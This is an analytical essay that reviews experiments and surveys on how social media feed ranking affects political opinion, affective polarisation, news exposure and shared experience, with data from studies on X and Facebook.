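A politically balanced feed can still consist mostly of insults. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostility people saw without changing the political balance of their feeds. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X who supported one of the two main parties and had at least some politics in their feeds. After three days without changes, a browser extension reordered each person's feed for seven days.

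A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed. One experiment moved them far down the feed, and the other added more of them. The table compares each experiment's treatment group with its control group.

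| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the control group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Change in anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues point out that two degrees of warmth is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party usually change in three years. The effect is less certain than this comparison suggests, because both confidence intervals come close to zero. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be an odd coincidence if hostile posts had no effect. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long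 the change lasted. The differences in emotion were no longer statistically significant by then.

These results may help explain why the Facebook experiments found so little. When Nyhan and colleagues removed a third of people's like-minded content, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what they saw. If hostility changes feelings and mere agreement does not, their experiment was unlikely to have much effect. The people on X may instead have benefited from seeing less politics of any kind. A third of the political posts in their feeds were hostile, so moving those down would have removed a lot of politics.

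An experiment on X found that ranking could change political opinions without affecting how people felt about the other party. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X was not involved. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one.

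Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off changed nothing. Affective polarisation did not change significantly in either case.

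Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, but only 3% more liberal ones. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. People who turn the ranking off therefore still follow the accounts it led them to. This could be why Guess and colleagues saw no change in attitudes when they turned off the ranking on Facebook.

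The explanation is plausible but not certain. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. The result held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the two groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how easily they change their minds. Only about 1,200 people had been using the chronological feed at the start, so the size of the effect is also uncertain.

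The experiment gives good evidence that a ranking system can influence opinion, but it doesn't show that narrower exposure did so. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts was 9.3% in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one, so ranking showed them more of the other side. Among Republicans and independents, the share was 54.2% in the ranked feed and 52.4% in the chronological one. They appear to account for most of the shift in opinion, although ranking made their feeds only slightly more one-sided. Ranking raised the conservative share in both groups, which is a different problem from showing each side more of its own views.

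### Weeks, years and whole societies

None of these experiments lasted longer than three months, while many people have used social media for over a decade. How much this matters depends on whether small effects accumulate or fade. Suppose a one-sided feed moves someone's views by $e$ each week, and a share $d$ of the earlier change wears off:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-d)\,x_t+e$$

Here $x_t$ is the total change after $t$ weeks. The table uses an invented weekly effect of 0.002 standard deviations.

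| Share of the change that fades each week | Total after 13 weeks | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.026 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.02 |

After three months, all three cases would look much the same, and most of the estimates by Nyhan and colleagues are too imprecise to distinguish any of them from zero. After five years, the effect would be considerable in one case and negligible in another. Attitudes may also change at different speeds. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the 2026 experiment on X works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly while political identity takes much longer.

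Experiments on individuals also miss anything that affects both groups equally. Suppose ranking rewards angry politicians, and politicians respond by becoming angrier. Television reports what they say, so people with chronological feeds hear it too. If both groups become more hostile by the same amount, the experiment finds no effect, because it measures only the difference between them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their experiments hold the supply of videos fixed, while real producers respond to what gets views. Similarly, people in the chronological experiment saw posts by friends whose own feeds were still ranked.

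An average can also hide a minority with much narrower exposure. In the United States, 20.6% of Facebook's monthly users, nearly 48 million people, got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

Large effects remain possible, but this is no reason to believe in them, and the table is equally consistent with an effect that stays negligible. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results differed between new and long-standing Facebook users, although this is only indirect evidence about whether effects accumulate. If people answer every null result by asking for a longer experiment, no experiment could refute their claim. Better evidence would come from following new users for years, or from comparing places that got the same system at different times.

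Experiments in which people leave a platform have sometimes found political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. But deactivation removes friends' posts, news, arguments and advertising at once, so the experiment cannot show that narrow exposure caused the change.

### What a survey can show about cause

A survey can easily reach long-term users of a platform. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026) surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election in 2025. More than half had had an account for over ten years. The questions covered how aware people were that Facebook selects what they see, how varied they thought their sources were, how far their feeds confirmed their beliefs, and how repetitively they interacted with posts.

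People who were more aware of the selection also tended to report that their feeds confirmed their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.38. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues conclude that awareness does not protect people and that platform design plays a decisive role. Some people in the survey knew about the selection and still described a one-sided feed, which is a fair reason not to rely on media education alone. But the survey can't show that awareness doesn't help, because the same people might have had even narrower feeds without it. They may also have become aware of the selection because their feeds were so repetitive.

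The survey provides no evidence that Facebook's design caused anything. The researchers surveyed people only once, all of them Facebook users, and did not see their feeds. They themselves describe the survey as unsuitable for causal conclusions. Only 6.8% of the 6,625 people who opened it completed it, and they were probably unusually interested in the subject.

According to the paper's abstract, the largest group of respondents was also young, aware of the selection and strongly inclined to confirm its own beliefs, but the reported averages imply that this group was the smallest. Its members scored 1.98 standard deviations above average on repetitive interaction, while the other two groups scored 0.08 above and 0.32 below. Since these scores must average to zero across the whole sample, the high-scoring group must have been about 7% of it, or 33 people. Its members also scored high on all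 four scales, including the one for varied sources, so some of them may simply tend to agree with survey statements.

### Conflict from meeting opponents

The filter bubble argument assumes that people become hostile to the other side because they seldom hear from it. A rival explanation is that constant exposure makes them hostile. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant.

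Törnberg (2022) offers an explanation in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*. In a town where people argue about a new road, the local school and national politics, two neighbours who vote for different parties may both hate the road, so neither can dismiss the other entirely. Online, they spend more time arguing with strangers about national politics, and their positions on every issue begin to line up with their party's. In Törnberg's simulation, contact beyond people's own neighbourhoods replaces many overlapping disagreements with one large divide between parties, which suggests that breaking people out of their bubbles could worsen polarization.

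The evidence for the rival account is mixed too. Piccardi and colleagues cite the result of Bail and colleagues alongside a 2021 experiment by Levy, in which more exposure to the other side on Facebook reduced polarisation. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, the share of content from the other side rose by about a third without any measurable backlash. That result counts against both the view that contact with opponents generally inflames people and the view that it generally calms them.

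What opponents say may matter more than how often people encounter them. Levy's participants heard from ordinary news outlets, while those of Bail and colleagues heard from politicians and commentators, many of whom make a living from attacking the other side. But hostility can also spread without any contact with opponents. The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added to people's feeds agreed with those people's own politics, and they still made people feel colder towards the other party.

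### Whether changed attitudes damage public life

Even if narrower exposure changes people, the change has to do damage to count as social harm. A conservative shift in opinion is not harmful in itself, since conservatives would welcome it and others would welcome an equal shift to the left. The objection to X's ranking has to be about how it produced the shift, for example that a private company influenced voters without telling them.

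Dislike of the other party is easier to count as a harm, because people who despise their opponents may refuse to compromise with them or excuse cheating by their own side. But the link from dislike to such behavior also needs evidence. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts change how warmly people feel toward the other party, and a person who feels two degrees colder may still respect election results and vote as before.

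Some of the Facebook experiments also measured election-related outcomes. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on respect for election norms or beliefs about election misconduct. Iyer reports that chronological feeds made no difference to turnout. These results have the same limits as those on polarisation, but they don't support the idea that one-sided feeds were undermining the election in ways that opinion questions missed.

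A ranking system that moved just 1% of voters from one party to the other could decide a close election. But a filter bubble that made equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans more loyal would favour neither party and leave the result about the same. Its harm would have to come from something else, such as a legislature that can no longer agree on a budget. The experiments cannot measure that kind of harm, because the treatment and control groups live under the same legislature.

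### Harms that do not depend on polarisation

Even if recommender systems made nobody more extreme or hostile, they could still leave people with less in common. Sunstein wanted citizens to share experiences, and two neighbours with different feeds may have no news stories to talk about. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found 58% fewer posts from news organisations in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and about a fifth more from entertainment accounts. In another Facebook experiment that Iyer describes, participants whose feeds had no reshared posts saw less political news and knew less about recent news, although the difference in knowledge was no longer clear once the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook users in general. Ranking can therefore reduce how much news people see, and possibly how much they know. Its effect on knowledge seems limited, though, since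 people with chronological feeds saw more politics and learned no more.

Outside news, personalised podcast recommendations made listeners' choices differ more, and Netflix's improved recommender drew viewing away from the biggest hits. Both leave people with slightly less in common. It is harder to say whether this harms society, since shared knowledge of public events, such as a budget crisis, probably matters more to a country than shared entertainment.

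Losing chance discoveries harms individuals, and it can also affect a culture if new styles never find an audience. The strongest evidence that systems overlook tastes came from the short-video platform whose users liked celebrity videos it had rarely shown them. But recommenders also introduce people to new things. Users who switched to X's ranked feed found new accounts and chose to follow them, the kind of discovery Pariser feared people would lose. Those accounts leaned to one side, so counting discoveries isn't enough to judge a system.

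People with minority tastes have reason to want like-minded recommendation, which helped them most in the study of jokes. They risk being poorly served when a system recommends hits because it has little evidence, as often happened in the simulations of collaborative filtering. The musicians and film-makers who serve these tastes can remain hard to find even when their audience is well served. At the Canadian retailer, little-known products sold more with recommendations but lost market share, and at Netflix the least popular half of titles hardly gained from better technology.

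Lastly, people depend on a selection they cannot inspect, which is a concern even if the selection is broad and fair. In the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues, the extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down the feeds of the group shown fewer of them. Across all groups, 74% of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. A company could presumably make a similar change without its users noticing.

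Researchers also have trouble finding out what platforms change. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effects of most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes are still not public, and that platforms have no duty to register such changes in advance. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its ranking during the study. There is no evidence that Facebook did this in 2020, and it had another obvious reason to make the changes, but outsiders would have had trouble finding out if it had. Facebook also stopped updating the data that Bagchi and colleagues used to detect the effect of the changes, and X published its code without the training data.

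Newspapers have always selected news without explaining every decision, but all readers of a newspaper get the same front page, so a rival or a reader can point out what is missing. A personal feed has only one reader, who sees what the system chose and not what it left out. To check for omissions, that person would need a list of the rejected posts, or at least someone else's feed for comparison.
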